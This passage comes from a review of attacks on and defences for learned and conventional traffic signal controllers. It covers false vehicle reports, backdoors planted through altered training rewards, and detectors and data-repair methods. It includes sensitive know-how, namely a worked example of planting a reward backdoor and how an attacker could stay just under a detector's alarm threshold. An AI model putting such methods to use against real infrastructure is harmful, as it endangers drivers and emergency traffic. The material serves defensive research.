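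These figures are for a severe and rather conspicuous attack. A signal that gives one approach all the green gives the others none, and a controller that enforced a maximum green would not allow it. Staff would also receive complaints quickly. Thodi, Mulumba and Jabari (2020), in *Noticeability Versus Impact in Traffic Signal Tampering*, searched for attacks that reduce traffic flow as much as possible while changing the timings as little as possible. In their model, small, well-chosen changes could still severely disrupt traffic across a network.

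Thodi and colleagues' experiments suggest that this vulnerability does not depend on the level of demand. Laszka and colleagues' results differ greatly between morning and midday, but those two scenarios differ in the directions of travel as well as the volume of traffic, so the studies may not conflict.

Defenders who cannot afford to secure every signal can use the same search and start with the signals in the worst attack. Ghafouri and colleagues propose an equivalent ranking of sensors. Laszka, Abbas and Vorobeychik (2019) argue that attackers will always find a way into some devices, so operators should also plan to limit the damage from successful attacks.

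### Delay but not collisions

Researchers often argue that an attacker who reaches the timing or dispatching software can cause delay but not collisions, because the conflict monitor or the interlocking can override that software. For road signals, Laszka and colleagues state without reservation that hardware failsafes prevent an attacker from causing accidents. Feng and colleagues are more careful, saying that an attacker who can only send false data would have difficulty causing conflicting greens.

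The argument holds only if the attacker cannot alter the safety device, the device checks everything that could lead to a collision, whatever deceives the optimising software does not also deceive the device, and the restrictive state it imposes is safe in practice.

#### The attacker cannot alter the safety device

Fixed safety devices protect well against an attacker who can only supply false data. Feng and colleagues explain that manufacturers fix most safety-critical functions in hardware or firmware, so bad input cannot make the controller produce an unsafe plan. Learned controllers can keep this protection, as the Cologne controller does with its fixed list of permitted phases.

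Protection against conflicting green signals is much less certain if an attacker has access to the signal equipment itself. *Intersection Management and Cybersecurity* describes the conflict monitor as a hardware-level failsafe, but according to Feng and colleagues, some monitors rely on firmware, which is software stored in the device. *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure* (Ning, Zhang and Remias, 2019) showed in laboratory tests that an attacker could defeat the protection and display green in every direction. The tests did not show that false traffic data could do the same, and the city that worked with the researchers has since corrected its vulnerable cabinets.

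Transport Canada's *ITS Cyber Security Briefing Document* (2026) says that safety systems can themselves become targets, partly because attackers could use control over them for extortion. It warns that people could be seriously injured if an attacker compromised the failsafes. Operators therefore have to protect the monitor itself from attack and cannot assume that it will still work after a break-in.

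#### The device checks everything that could lead to a collision

A conflict monitor checks only the lamps, so it would accept a red light that lasts six minutes, even though some drivers will eventually decide that the signal is broken and drive through it. Stern and Kiani write that congestion from false data makes accidents more likely because irritated drivers behave unpredictably. They did not measure this, and their simulation counts stopped vehicles, not crashes. A limit on how long a red can last, enforced outside the learned software, would prevent the extreme cases, but it would not stop impatient drivers from crossing on red.

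Queues can also create a danger away from the junction. Suppose that approach B in the illustration has a level crossing 300 metres before the junction. If each car takes up seven metres, the queue grows by nearly a kilometre an hour and reaches the tracks in about 18 minutes. Every lamp at the junction would be working correctly, and the monitor would find no fault.

Railways and road agencies know this danger from ordinary congestion. Many traffic signals near level crossings are linked to the railway equipment, so an approaching train interrupts the normal timing and gives cars on the tracks a green light to leave. Drivers must also wait until their exit is clear before they enter the crossing, and some crossings have detectors that check for obstacles before a train may proceed. These measures protect well against a queue at one junction, provided that the railway link overrides the learned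 software. They are weaker against a wider attack, because a green light does not help a driver if the road beyond the junction is full.

A simpler objection is that an attack could delay ambulances. A patient who reaches hospital too late is physically harmed without any collision, so the argument can be correct and still give a false picture of safety. Many cities give emergency vehicles priority at signals, and drivers can usually make some room, but priority only changes the light and does not remove the cars in front of the ambulance. Laszka and colleagues measured average travel time, which does not show how many emergency journeys would become dangerously late.

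Fixed safety devices give stronger protection on railways than on roads, because the interlocking checks each train movement in advance and full train protection guards against a driver passing the end of the movement authority. False data that reached only the traffic management system would delay trains but would not put two of them on the same section of track.

#### The same deception does not reach both

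False queue reports and miscounted cars cannot affect the lamp voltages that a conflict monitor measures. The separation is less clear when a learned function and a safety function share a sensor. If one camera both counts traffic and confirms that a level crossing is clear, a single manipulated image could affect both functions. On a railway, false occupancy data that reached only the traffic management system would disrupt the order of trains, whereas false data from the track circuits could cause the interlocking to act on wrong information. Designers can avoid the problem by giving the safety function its own sensor, though this requires extra equipment and maintenance.

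Shared networks raise a similar difficulty. Learned controllers need data, and connected vehicles need data on when the lights will change, so agencies have reasons to link cabinets that once stood alone. *Hardening the Economical Acquisition of Intersection Data to Improve System Integrity* (Das, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy called a data diode, whose hardware lets signal data leave the cabinet but blocks anything from entering. An earlier stage of the project tested the device at a junction in Owosso, Michigan.

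The device suits services that only read data, such as warnings to drivers about to run a red light. It cannot carry phase requests from learned software outside the cabinet, because those requests must travel inwards. For live control, the operator needs a second barrier that accepts only a short list of permitted requests, much as an interlocking does with route requests.

#### The restrictive state is safe in practice

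A junction on flashing red moves far less traffic than one with working signals. Feng and colleagues cite a simulation of downtown Austin in which switching only a few junctions to flashing red increased total delay by more than 400 per cent. According to Ning and colleagues, a technician then has to reset the monitor on site. An attacker who wanted disruption might therefore need only to trigger the monitor, and how quickly the city recovered would depend on how many technicians it could send out.

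Flashing red also leaves drivers to decide who goes next, which is harder at large junctions with several lanes on each approach, especially for pedestrians. It is still much better than conflicting greens, but it is better suited to a rare equipment fault than to hundreds of junctions flashing red at once.

The same problem is more serious on railways. If an attack disables the interlocking or its connections to the track, trains stop, which is safe at first. But passengers cannot stay in stopped trains for a day, so staff start authorising movements by voice and written procedure. They must then use memory and paperwork to do what the interlocking did automatically, often under pressure and with little recent practice. Low speeds and strict rules for repeating messages reduce the danger but do not eliminate it.

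Losing a learned dispatching tool alone should not lead to this. Signallers could choose routes themselves, and the interlocking would still check each one. Trains would run late, perhaps very late if few staff remembered how to manage a busy junction without the tool. Operators therefore gain a good deal by making sure that a failure of the traffic management system does not also disable the interlocking.

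#### When the learned component is the safety function

The argument assumes that a conventional safety device acts after the learned one. No such device acts after a learned replacement for the conflict monitor, or after a camera that reads lineside signals on a line without train protection. If an attacker made such a camera read red as green, the interlocking could not stop the train, even though it had set the correct signal.

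A designer can return final control to conventional equipment by adding a safety shield, a checkable component that blocks or replaces unsafe outputs of a learned one. Shielding signal timing is straightforward because the shield mostly needs a list of permitted phases and a few time limits. A camera that reads signals is much harder to shield. To reject a wrong "green", the shield needs another source of information that the light is red, such as a radio message from the interlocking, and a train with a reliable source of that kind needs the camera less.

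## Simulated attacks that feed false traffic data to a learned controller

A fixed list of permitted phases prevents a learned controller from showing conflicting greens, but it does not limit how long each road waits. Several research groups have measured in traffic simulators how much delay an attacker could cause with false reports alone. Saleh and colleagues give the most detailed results for a learned controller, the one at the Cologne junction. An older attack on a non-learning controller gives the best indication of how much of the damage comes from learning.

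### Fake cars at the Cologne junction

The Cologne controller gets its queue lengths and waiting times from messages sent by vehicles. In the simulated attack, one compromised car or roadside transmitter sits on the northern approach. The attacker can observe the queues on that approach and the current signal phase, but not the traffic on the other three approaches or the inside of the model. The attacker can only add fake vehicles to the reported queues in the northern approach's two lanes, so real vehicles stay in the count and reports from the other approaches are unaltered.

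A budget caps the number of fake vehicles in each lane, so a budget of ten allows twenty across the two-lane approach. Saleh and colleagues ran most of the attacks with eight traffic seeds, random starting numbers that vary the simulated traffic. Their main measure is the average time vehicles in the network have spent waiting. They calculated it from the vehicles' true positions, so the fake vehicles do not distort it.

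| Attacker | Knowledge of the controller | Average wait, 10 fake vehicles per lane | Average wait, 20 fake vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Adds a random number of vehicles | None | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Uses an imitation of the controller | Its visible choices | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always reports the largest feasible queue | None | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Has the controller's internal numbers, same restrictions | Complete | 17.0 s | – |
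| Has the internal numbers, may alter any input | Complete | 56.4 s | – |

The last two rows come from a separate comparison with ten seeds, in which the attacker with the imitation model caused an average wait of 16.4 seconds. Excluding the random attacker, the restricted attackers' results therefore differ by about as much as results vary between runs.

The attacker builds the imitation by recording the queues on the northern approach and the phases that follow, then training a second neural network to predict the phase. This copy was right 79 per cent of the time. A copy trained on the reports from all four approaches was right 99 per cent of the time but hardly improved the attack. With ten fake vehicles per lane, it raised the average wait to 16.7 seconds, slightly more than the poorer copy did. With twenty, the average wait rose to 26.7 seconds, slightly less than with the poorer copy.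 A statistical test did not show that the two attackers were equivalent to within two seconds, so Saleh and colleagues call them comparable rather than equivalent.

Knowledge of the model added almost nothing to the attack. An attacker can use the controller, or a copy of it, to work out which inputs to change, in which direction and by how much. Here the inputs are already fixed, the direction is always up, and the best amount is nearly always the maximum, so the sophisticated attacker ends up filling both lanes to the cap, as the crudest attacker does.

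The random attacker's results support this explanation. Random inflation nearly doubled the average wait, although Saleh and colleagues say it fails. With a budget of twenty fake vehicles per lane, it caused 16.2 seconds of waiting, about as much as the imitation model caused with ten. A random attacker uses only part of the budget on average, so the number of fake vehicles seems to matter much more than how cleverly the attacker chooses it.

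The attacker who caused 56 seconds of waiting could change all sixteen inputs in either direction, and so could make a crowded road look empty. A single car on one road would not have that power. The figure is useful as a ceiling for the controller's behaviour, but it is not a realistic estimate of the threat from a roadside transmitter.

With an imitation model, the attacker can search either for false reports that push the controller away from its intended phase, which disrupts the junction, or for reports that win green for the attacker's own road. The attacker also needs to send false reports at only 77 per cent of decisions, whereas the simple rule sends them at every decision. Saleh and colleagues describe the choice of who is delayed as the model's main contribution, but their results support the claim only weakly. They do not compare the two goals side by side, and the simple rule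 already favours the attacker's road. Under that rule, vehicles on the northern approach waited 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 18.3 seconds on the other approaches, so a driver who only wants a green light would not need a model.

Attacks can also be too infrequent to work. Saleh and colleagues tried a published method that sends false data only when the controller seems close to choosing a different phase. Such moments were rare on this controller, so the method acted at only 4 per cent of decisions and left the average wait unchanged. It might do better with other settings.

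### Where the delay went

With the imitation model and ten fake vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. On the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. These averages cover only vehicles in the eight lanes with signals, so they do not combine to give the network figure.

The cause was that the northern approach got too much green. Its share rose from 46 to 66 per cent, and to 72 per cent with twenty fake vehicles per lane. The controller also changed phase at 54 per cent of decisions instead of 82 per cent, so it lost less time to yellow. This improved one ordinary measure of the junction's efficiency, the seconds of green in every hour, but the extra green went to a road with few real cars.

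An operator who watched the average wait for the whole junction would probably notice that it had almost tripled, but one who checked only the northern approach would find nothing wrong.

The attack also worked in lighter and heavier traffic. Ten fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds with 20 per cent less traffic, and from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds with 20 per cent more. The proportional increase was larger in lighter traffic, which makes sense because twenty fake vehicles then outnumber the real ones by more.

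Saleh and colleagues also trained five separate controllers with the same method and attacked each one with ten fake vehicles per lane. The average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and waits under attack ranged from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds across the five controllers. The controller behind their main figures was therefore unusually easy to disrupt, and "more than doubled" describes the typical increase better than "tripled". They still list as a limitation that all results come from one trained controller, which contradicts this test and may be left over from an earlier draft.

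In the study, the average wait under the learned controller was 28.4 seconds during the strongest realistic attack. This was still shorter than the 38.9 seconds drivers waited at the same junction under a fixed-time plan with no attack.

The comparison with the fixed plan is too favourable to the learned controller to be a good argument for installing it despite the risk. A gap of 5 to 39 seconds suggests that the fixed plan suited the traffic badly. Saleh and colleagues report no result for a vehicle-actuated controller or an adaptive system such as SCOOT. If a well-tuned actuated controller had averaged ten seconds, the attacked controller would have been clearly worse than a cheap and familiar alternative.

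### Random errors at four junctions

Stern and Kiani tested a cruder attack on a larger network. It sent false counts to all four of their Hennepin County junctions at the same time. At each junction, the attack added a random number of vehicles to the counts for one randomly chosen phase. The average number added ranged from one in the mildest version to five in the most severe. They simulated 45 minutes of peak traffic and 45 minutes of off-peak traffic, with ten runs for each level of attack, and counted the stopped vehicles across the corridor.

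The baseline was a fixed-time plan from Webster's method, a standard formula that sets the cycle length and green times from average demand. The false counts had no effect on this plan. With accurate data, the learned controllers left fewer vehicles standing than the fixed plan during off-peak periods. They were also generally better at peak, although demand was so high that queues grew under every controller. The learned controllers performed worse as the false counts grew.

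The results appear as curves, and the text does not give percentages or the level of attack at which the learned controllers lose their advantage over the fixed plan. A city would need to know that level to decide whether to switch to fixed timing during a suspected attack.

The experiment tests reliability as much as security, because the false counts were random and untargeted, and a batch of faulty detectors could produce something similar. A controller that a few random false vehicle counts can disturb would have trouble on an ordinary street, where detectors often fail.

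Some of this fragility may come from short training. The controllers were trained on ten runs of 200 steps, with three units of simulated time per step. If the unit is one second, that is 100 minutes of traffic, compared with more than eleven days for the Cologne controller. Longer training might have made them steadier or even more reliant on the counts, but Stern and Kiani did not test this.

### One car that reports many others

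Saleh and colleagues acknowledge the objection that one car should not be able to appear as twenty in the Cologne attack. They assume that the attacker either controls a device that reports the total for a whole approach or holds several Sybil identities, which are fake identities that the system accepts as separate vehicles. A system that issued credentials strictly and counted each one once would make it much harder to use Sybil identities.

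The objection is weaker for cooperative perception, in which connected cars report their own position and the vehicles their sensors detect, because one message can legitimately describe many vehicles. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, simulated an attacker who invents one such car and the vehicles it supposedly detects. The attack increased average vehicle delay under a learned controller by 62.5 per cent.

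Unlike the Cologne controller, theirs can only keep the current phase or move to the next in a set order at each step. It decides based on the number and speed of vehicles on each stretch of road. Because it cannot jump to the phase that a false report favours, the damage may be limited, although the study does not isolate this effect. The attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning program. It chooses an approach road and how many vehicles to invent on each stretch, and its reward rises with total delay and falls with the number of fake vehicles.

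Li and colleagues call the attack black-box, but the attacking program receives all the traffic data that the controller receives, which is much more than the attacker on one Cologne approach has. They present the study as work in progress. Comparing its 62.5 per cent with the near tripling at Cologne would not show which controller is safer, because the junction, the traffic, the measure and the attacker all differ.

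### Earlier attacks on learned signals

Drivers may have more reason to shorten their own journeys than to jam a city. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, simulated a group trying to shorten its own journeys on a road network from Monaco with 30 signalised junctions. Thirty of the 493 cars colluded, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles at each junction. The controllers had learned to cooperate with those at neighbouring junctions, and the attackers did not know how the controllers made decisions.

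| What each colluding car reports | Average wait, colluding cars | Average wait, other cars |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle (honest) | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| A random number up to ten | 3.1 s | 34.7 s |
| Always five | 4.6 s | 34.5 s |
| Always ten | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| A number that the cars learned to choose together | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

Qu and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the cars used reinforcement learning and shared information with one another. These cars waited 41 per cent less than cars that always claimed to be ten vehicles, but the gain in seconds is small. Always claiming ten saved 13.4 of the 14.2 seconds that the learned method saved, and average journey times differed by less than one second in about 70. The cars needed roughly 3,000 simulated runs to learn their method, whereas always claiming ten required no training.

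The Monaco result therefore agrees with the Cologne one, although the studies used different networks and different attackers. In both, nearly all of the attack's effect came from exaggerating at all, and learning to exaggerate well added little. The harm to other drivers is less certain. Their average wait rose by about half when the colluding cars always claimed ten. But it varied by more than twelve seconds between the five groups of cars that Qu and colleagues sampled, so the differences between the dishonest rows in the last column may be noise.

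Larger groups saved more time in total but less per car, because members who arrive at the same junction from different roads compete for a green light. A service that sold false reports to drivers would therefore become less valuable to each customer as it grew.

One suggested remedy is for agencies to update their controllers often. Qu and colleagues estimate that 1,000 training runs could take at least a year on real roads, so frequent updates might keep an agency ahead of the attackers. This would help against cars that have to learn their attack, but it would do little against cars that always claim ten unless the new controllers also gave less weight to large reports.

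*Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Zhang and Chuah, 2021) adapts two methods from research on adversarial examples in image recognition to the traffic data that a signal controller receives. One method changes the inputs very slightly, in the direction that most disturbs the decision. The other looks for the inputs with the most influence and changes those.

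The project report *Improving Security and User Privacy in Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers (TSC)* (2022) covers attacks on single junctions and on networks, with and without access to the model. It states that congestion rose in both settings but gives no delay figures. The second method had to change at least 40 per cent of the inputs to mislead the controller. The Cologne attacker changed only two of sixteen inputs, or about 13 per cent, but by as many as twenty vehicles each. Attack methods from image recognition are designed to make changes too small for a person to see. Nobody checks each count sent to a signal controller by eye, so an attacker may have no reason to keep the changes small.

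### The same channel with a written algorithm

All of these controllers used machine learning, so the experiments cannot show whether learning made them vulnerable. An earlier attack on a conventional system offers a comparison. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) analysed the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which the U.S. Department of Transportation sponsored. Its hand-written algorithm receives the position and speed of each connected car, estimates when the car will reach the stop line, and searches for the signal plan with the lowest total delay. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had reduced delay by 26.6 per cent.

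The attacker in this study has one car, which identifies itself correctly and signs its messages with a valid certificate but reports a false position and speed. The car could be parked at a petrol station beside the junction. Chen and colleagues took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, typically with about 100 vehicles each, and tried every possible false report on each one. With I-SIG's default settings, the most damaging report increased total delay by 68.1 per cent on average, leaving traffic 23.4 per cent worse off than without the system.

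They also found out why. By default, I-SIG plans only two stages ahead, so each phase gets one green in the plan. The algorithm first minimises the number of unserved vehicles, and only then delay. Suppose the real queue on one road needs 15 seconds of green, and false data shows another car arriving after 35 seconds. The plan holds the green for the fake car, so traffic on the other roads waits for about 20 seconds while no cars use the green.

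When Chen and colleagues let the algorithm plan five stages ahead, the most damaging false data found by the same search increased delay by an average of only 11.5 per cent, because a late car could now wait for a second green. The developers had known that longer plans were slightly better for traffic, but the cheap processor in the roadside computer was too slow for them, and the shorter plans left the controller more vulnerable to attack. The computer had to finish within the minimum green, usually five to seven seconds, and planning three stages took more than three seconds before any other work.

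Longer plans stopped helping when some cars were not connected. I-SIG then has to estimate the unconnected vehicles, and it fills in a queue in front of a connected car that has stopped far back in a lane. One false report can therefore add a queue of nonexistent cars to the estimate. To measure the effect over time, Chen and colleagues filmed traffic at a real junction for an hour, reproduced it in a simulator and attacked continuously.

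| Share of cars that are connected | Increase in total delay, two-stage plans | Increase in total delay, five-stage plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The reversal occurs because a five-stage plan may postpone real vehicles in favour of imaginary ones, and the next plan may postpone them again. In one run, the left-turn lanes overflowed after about 19 minutes and blocked the lanes beside them. From then on, about 22 per cent of arriving vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. The controller enforced its minimum and maximum green times throughout, but the turning cars got only the minimum each time, which was too short to clear them.

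### What learning contributes

One car sending false data nearly tripled total delay under I-SIG, which has no learned component, so this kind of failure does not require learning. The proportional increase was about the same as in the main Cologne result and larger than the average for the five retrained controllers. In both the I-SIG and Cologne attacks, the controller gave green to vehicles that did not exist because it had no independent way to check the reports. The formula at the worked junction had the same weakness.

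An attacker can also use machine learning against a controller that does not. Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained a program to choose how often to report fake vehicles to a conventional adaptive controller, which sets its timing from waiting times. The program learned to cause congestion on a chosen approach. Replacing a learned controller with a conventional one would therefore not prevent this kind of attack.

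Learning does affect how easily engineers can predict and repair the failure. Max pressure is a fixed rule that gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. If a phase serves two lanes, the exit roads are empty and all weights are equal, ten fake cars in each lane add 20 to that phase's total. Another phase then needs a queue at least 20 vehicles longer than it normally would to get green. An engineer can work this out before installation and decide whether it is acceptable. The Cologne controller probably has a similar threshold for each combination of queues, but nobody can read it from the network.

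Testing can partly make up for this. With up to twenty fake vehicles in each of two lanes, the Cologne attacker has only 441 possible reports at any one moment, so an engineer could try them all, much as Chen and colleagues did with I-SIG. It would be harder to try them in enough traffic situations. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their 873 snapshots, but they could read the algorithm and explain why the worst false report worked. From that, they could predict that longer plans would help when every car is connected.

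A learned controller would also need a different kind of repair from I-SIG. The developers of I-SIG could change the number of stages, though this would require a faster computer. A learned controller has no such setting, so its engineers would have to change the inputs or the training and then repeat the tests. Making the controller less sensitive to fake queues might also make it respond less well to real ones. Unlike I-SIG, a learned controller can also be attacked through its training, for example with a backdoor.

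These results do not amount to a controlled comparison, because the I-SIG and Cologne studies used different junctions, different measures and attackers with different powers. A proper test would feed the same false reports to a learned controller and a well-tuned conventional adaptive one, at the same junction and with the same traffic. Stern and Kiani and Saleh and colleagues compared learned control with fixed-time plans, which false live data cannot affect and which perform poorly when traffic varies. This favours the learned controller when the data is accurate and the fixed plan when it is false. The comparison is of little use for the choice most agencies face, since many junctions already respond to traffic in some way.

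### What the simulators leave out

Simulated drivers follow rules, but real drivers who have waited through three reds may turn off, block the junction or cross on red. None of the studies estimates how this would change the delay. Stern and Kiani acknowledge that they had to simplify human behaviour, which is much harder to model than vehicles. Drivers who take another route would shorten the queue at the attacked junction and might lengthen one elsewhere, which cannot be measured in a model of a single junction.

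The simulations also leave out the people who run the signals. In the hour-long attacks on I-SIG, nobody saw the blocked lanes on a camera and switched the junction to a fixed plan. Staff on duty at a traffic centre might do this within minutes, and most of the extra delay in that experiment built up after the first blockage. A response would take longer at night or during an attack on many junctions at once.

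The Cologne controller was frozen, so it could not learn to discount data from the northern approach, or learn a worse response. Freezing makes the results easier to interpret, and many agencies would probably freeze a controller in service for the same reason. But the figures describe only one state of one controller, and do not show what would happen if an agency retrained it each month on data that included the false reports.

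The largest assumption in these studies is that the attacker has access to the messages and can already insert false data. The studies then measure the damage. Chen and colleagues assume the least access, a single car whose owner has tampered with it. Stern and Kiani alter the counts at all four junctions at once, which would require either breaking into the network or interfering with many detectors simultaneously. Stern and Kiani also describe connected and automated vehicles as still somewhat speculative technologies. In 2018, Chen and colleagues cited an official estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years after a mandate for 95 per cent of vehicles to be connected.

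The live systems now sold as AI depend more on cameras than on messages from cars, judging by the public descriptions that name a sensor. An attacker at a junction that uses cameras would have to deceive the camera or break into its link to the controller. The random counts in the Hennepin County experiment could represent the result of such a break-in, but the experiment does not measure how difficult one would be.

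## Simulated attacks through training, and simulated defences

Someone who can interfere with a learned controller's training can build a fault into the model that the city later installs. Only a few published studies test this on traffic signals. Research on defences concentrates on false inputs, so most of the methods below would not help against a model altered before delivery.

### How training can hide a fault

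An attacker can poison the training data, for example by altering recorded traffic so that one road always looks busy. Altering the rewards is more direct, because it changes what the controller learns to aim for. Either method can make the controller worse in general, which tests should reveal, or plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. An attacker can also replace the trained model through an update.

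The Cologne reward can illustrate how altered rewards plant a backdoor. Suppose a main road has a long queue and already has green, while the attacker's car has waited 20 seconds on a side street. Keeping the green for another ten seconds lets five cars through, and switching lets only the attacker's car through. Counting only the queue part of the reward, which divides vehicles by 40, and ignoring new arrivals,

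honest reward: keep the green = 5/40 = 0.125; switch = 1/40 = 0.025

The controller learns to keep the green. Now suppose that in a small share of training runs the attacker's car drives in an unusual pattern, and that in those runs the reward counts only that car's waiting time, divided by 200:

altered reward: keep the green = −10/200 = −0.05; switch = 20/200 = 0.1

Training now favours the switch only when the pattern is present. The reward is left unaltered in every other run, so the controller would perform well in ordinary tests.

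Zhang, Gu and Zhang (2023), in *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems*, tested a backdoor with this effect and describe it as the first against learned signal control. The attacker triggers it with a special driving behaviour, after which the controller considers only the waiting time of the attacker's vehicle. According to their abstract, the attacks worked and had a "negligible impact" on normal operation, but the abstract gives no figures for either result, so the damage is hard to compare with the delays from fake vehicles at Cologne.

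A backdoor that gives one car a green light resembles the priority many cities give to ambulances. Other drivers would lose a few seconds each time. The risk grows if a supplier installs the same model at hundreds of junctions, because anyone who knew the trigger could use it at all of them. A planted behaviour that kept the wrong light green could do more harm.

The trigger has to be visible in the controller's inputs. At Cologne, a driving pattern would have to change the sixteen queue and waiting-time figures. An attacker has many more patterns to choose from if the controller receives the position and speed of every car. Even the simpler inputs are too varied to test completely. If each of the eight lanes can hold up to 40 queuing vehicles, there are about eight trillion combinations of queues, without counting waiting times.

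*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) had already explored backdoors in a related field, learned controllers that drive automated cars in ways meant to reduce traffic jams. A conflict monitor would not protect against these backdoors, because the model controls a car, not the lights.

### Altered rewards and well-timed attacks

Ren and colleagues published two attacks on learned signal control in 2024. One, *Promoting or Hindering*, targets the reward. In a comparison of earlier attacks, Saleh and colleagues note that it does not require the model's internal numbers, but they class it as unrealistic for a roadside attacker. A car that can send false messages still has no way to send a false reward.

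An attacker with access to the rewards may not need to change many. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning in general, presents a method that plants a backdoor through the rewards while distorting the training data as little as possible. An engineer auditing the training records would then have less to find. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers an attacker who can modify the rewards of several learners at once. The learners train offline, meaning on recorded data, as a city might do with its own traffic archive. The paper names traffic control as one application and reports no known defence against such an attack.

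*Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System* (2024) presents the other attack by Ren and colleagues, which does not interfere with training. It targets multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which controllers at several junctions learn together. The attacker has a limited budget and sends false data only in critical states, when the data is expected to reduce the controllers' total reward most. In simulation, the attack significantly reduced the system's performance.

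Saleh and colleagues tried a version of the attack at Cologne and found no effect, but this is weak evidence against the original attack because they rebuilt only its rule for choosing when to attack and applied it to a single junction. In a network, one bad decision can also send a queue into the next junction, which a test at one junction cannot show.

### Who could get that access

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Effect on a controller that no longer learns |
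|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data or altered rewards | Training records, the simulator or the reward code | Only if the attack came before training ended |
| Backdoor with a driving trigger | Influence over training, then a car at the junction | Remains until somebody replaces the model |
| Tampered update | The supplier's release system or the connection to the controller | Takes effect on installation |
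| False data in critical states | Live inputs at several junctions | Works while the attacker sends data |

Public descriptions of the systems in service give little detail about how suppliers train their models, so it is largely unknown whether suppliers' practice would allow the first three. If all training takes place in simulation on the supplier's own computers, a driver cannot influence it. The attacker would have to be an employee, a contractor or an intruder in the supplier's network. A supplier that builds on a ready-made model or someone else's simulator also has to trust whoever made it.

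If a model is retrained on street data, an attacker who sent false reports for a month could influence the next version without access to the supplier's computers. Digital signatures on updates would not prevent this, because the supplier would unknowingly sign the poisoned model, and the signature confirms only that the supplier released the file and that nobody changed it in transit.

### What the defences gain and cost

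| Defence | Measured gain on learned signals | Cost in normal traffic | Test against an attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting abnormal inputs | Combined detectors worked best | False alarms | None reported |
| Checking reports against traffic physics | None yet | False alarms when traffic really is unusual | Proposed, not done |
| Vehicle credentials and misbehaviour detection | None yet | Administration; possible exclusion of honest cars | None |
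| Rebuilding corrupted data | Shorter journeys on average, longer in some cases | A powerful processor; false alarms left out of the tests | None; attacks aimed at the controller |
| Training with faults or attacks | Steadier control when sensors fail | Possibly slower response to real surges | None reported |
| Sharing rewards only with neighbours | Fewer stopped vehicles, shown as a curve | None reported | None |
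| Falling back to fixed timing | False data has no effect | The whole benefit of live control | None |

#### Detecting abnormal inputs

Haydari and colleagues tested sequential detectors, which add up small signs of trouble over time instead of judging each reading alone. This keeps false alarms low without making detection slow. An ensemble of several detectors gave the best results against every attack and controller they tried, and required no assumptions about the attack.

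Suppose a simple detector of this type monitors a lane where the reported count is normally six vehicles. At each reading, the detector subtracts eight from the count and adds the result to a running score that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the score passes 15. One faulty report of 18 adds ten, which is not enough to raise the alarm, and the score then falls by two with each normal reading. An attacker who adds four vehicles to every report raises the score by two each time and sets off the alarm at the eighth reading.

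An attacker who knows the detector's settings can add two vehicles at every reading without setting off the alarm. The detector still helps, because two fake vehicles do less damage than twenty. But real counts vary far more than in this example, so an agency would have to choose looser settings, which would let an attacker add more fake vehicles undetected. The attacks that Haydari and colleagues adapted from image recognition are designed to mislead the controller, not to evade a detector.

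#### Checking reports against the road

Saleh and colleagues propose a lightweight first filter that compares reports from different approaches and limits how fast a reported queue can grow. They leave testing to future work and say it should include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Limiting how fast a reported queue can grow would probably achieve little by itself. If at most 0.5 vehicles a second can join a lane, its queue can grow by at most five vehicles in ten seconds. An attacker could stay within that limit, build up twenty fake vehicles in 40 seconds and then keep reporting them.

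Counting the cars that leave is a stronger check. A queue of 20 cars that gets 20 seconds of green should send about 10 across the stop line. If a wire loop there counts only two, the reported queue may be false, but the loop may also be broken or the exit road blocked. The agency then has to decide which source to trust, and if it dismisses a real queue, that road gets too little green time.

#### Vehicle credentials

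Credentials tie each message to a registered device, and misbehaviour detection looks for devices whose reports do not match the traffic around them. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes a radio method for finding fake identities. If several supposed cars transmit from the same device, their signals share the same propagation pattern.

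In the Cologne results, the crudest attack more than tripled the normal wait even with the cap halved to ten fake vehicles per lane. This suggests that a credential system would have to keep the number of fake vehicles very low. It would not help much against an attacker who controls a device that reports for a whole approach, because the attacker would need only one credential.

#### Rebuilding corrupted data

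In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to repair the data before it reaches the controller, which they leave unchanged. They use a diffusion model, trained to remove artificial noise from traffic records step by step. In service, the model starts from the suspicious readings and produces a plausible estimate of the traffic, using recent readings and the previous signal phase as context. If sensors are missing, it keeps the known values and fills in the rest.

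They tested the method in simulated networks based on Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Under attack, average travel time was 6.77 per cent lower overall, with the largest gain, 26 per cent, measured against RobustLight, an earlier diffusion defence by some of the same researchers. With missing sensors, the average improvement over RobustLight was 12.75 per cent. These averages hide large differences:

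| Simulated case | Fixed plan | No defence | RobustLight | MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, false data that leads to poor decisions | 428 s | 521 s | 388 s | 286 s |
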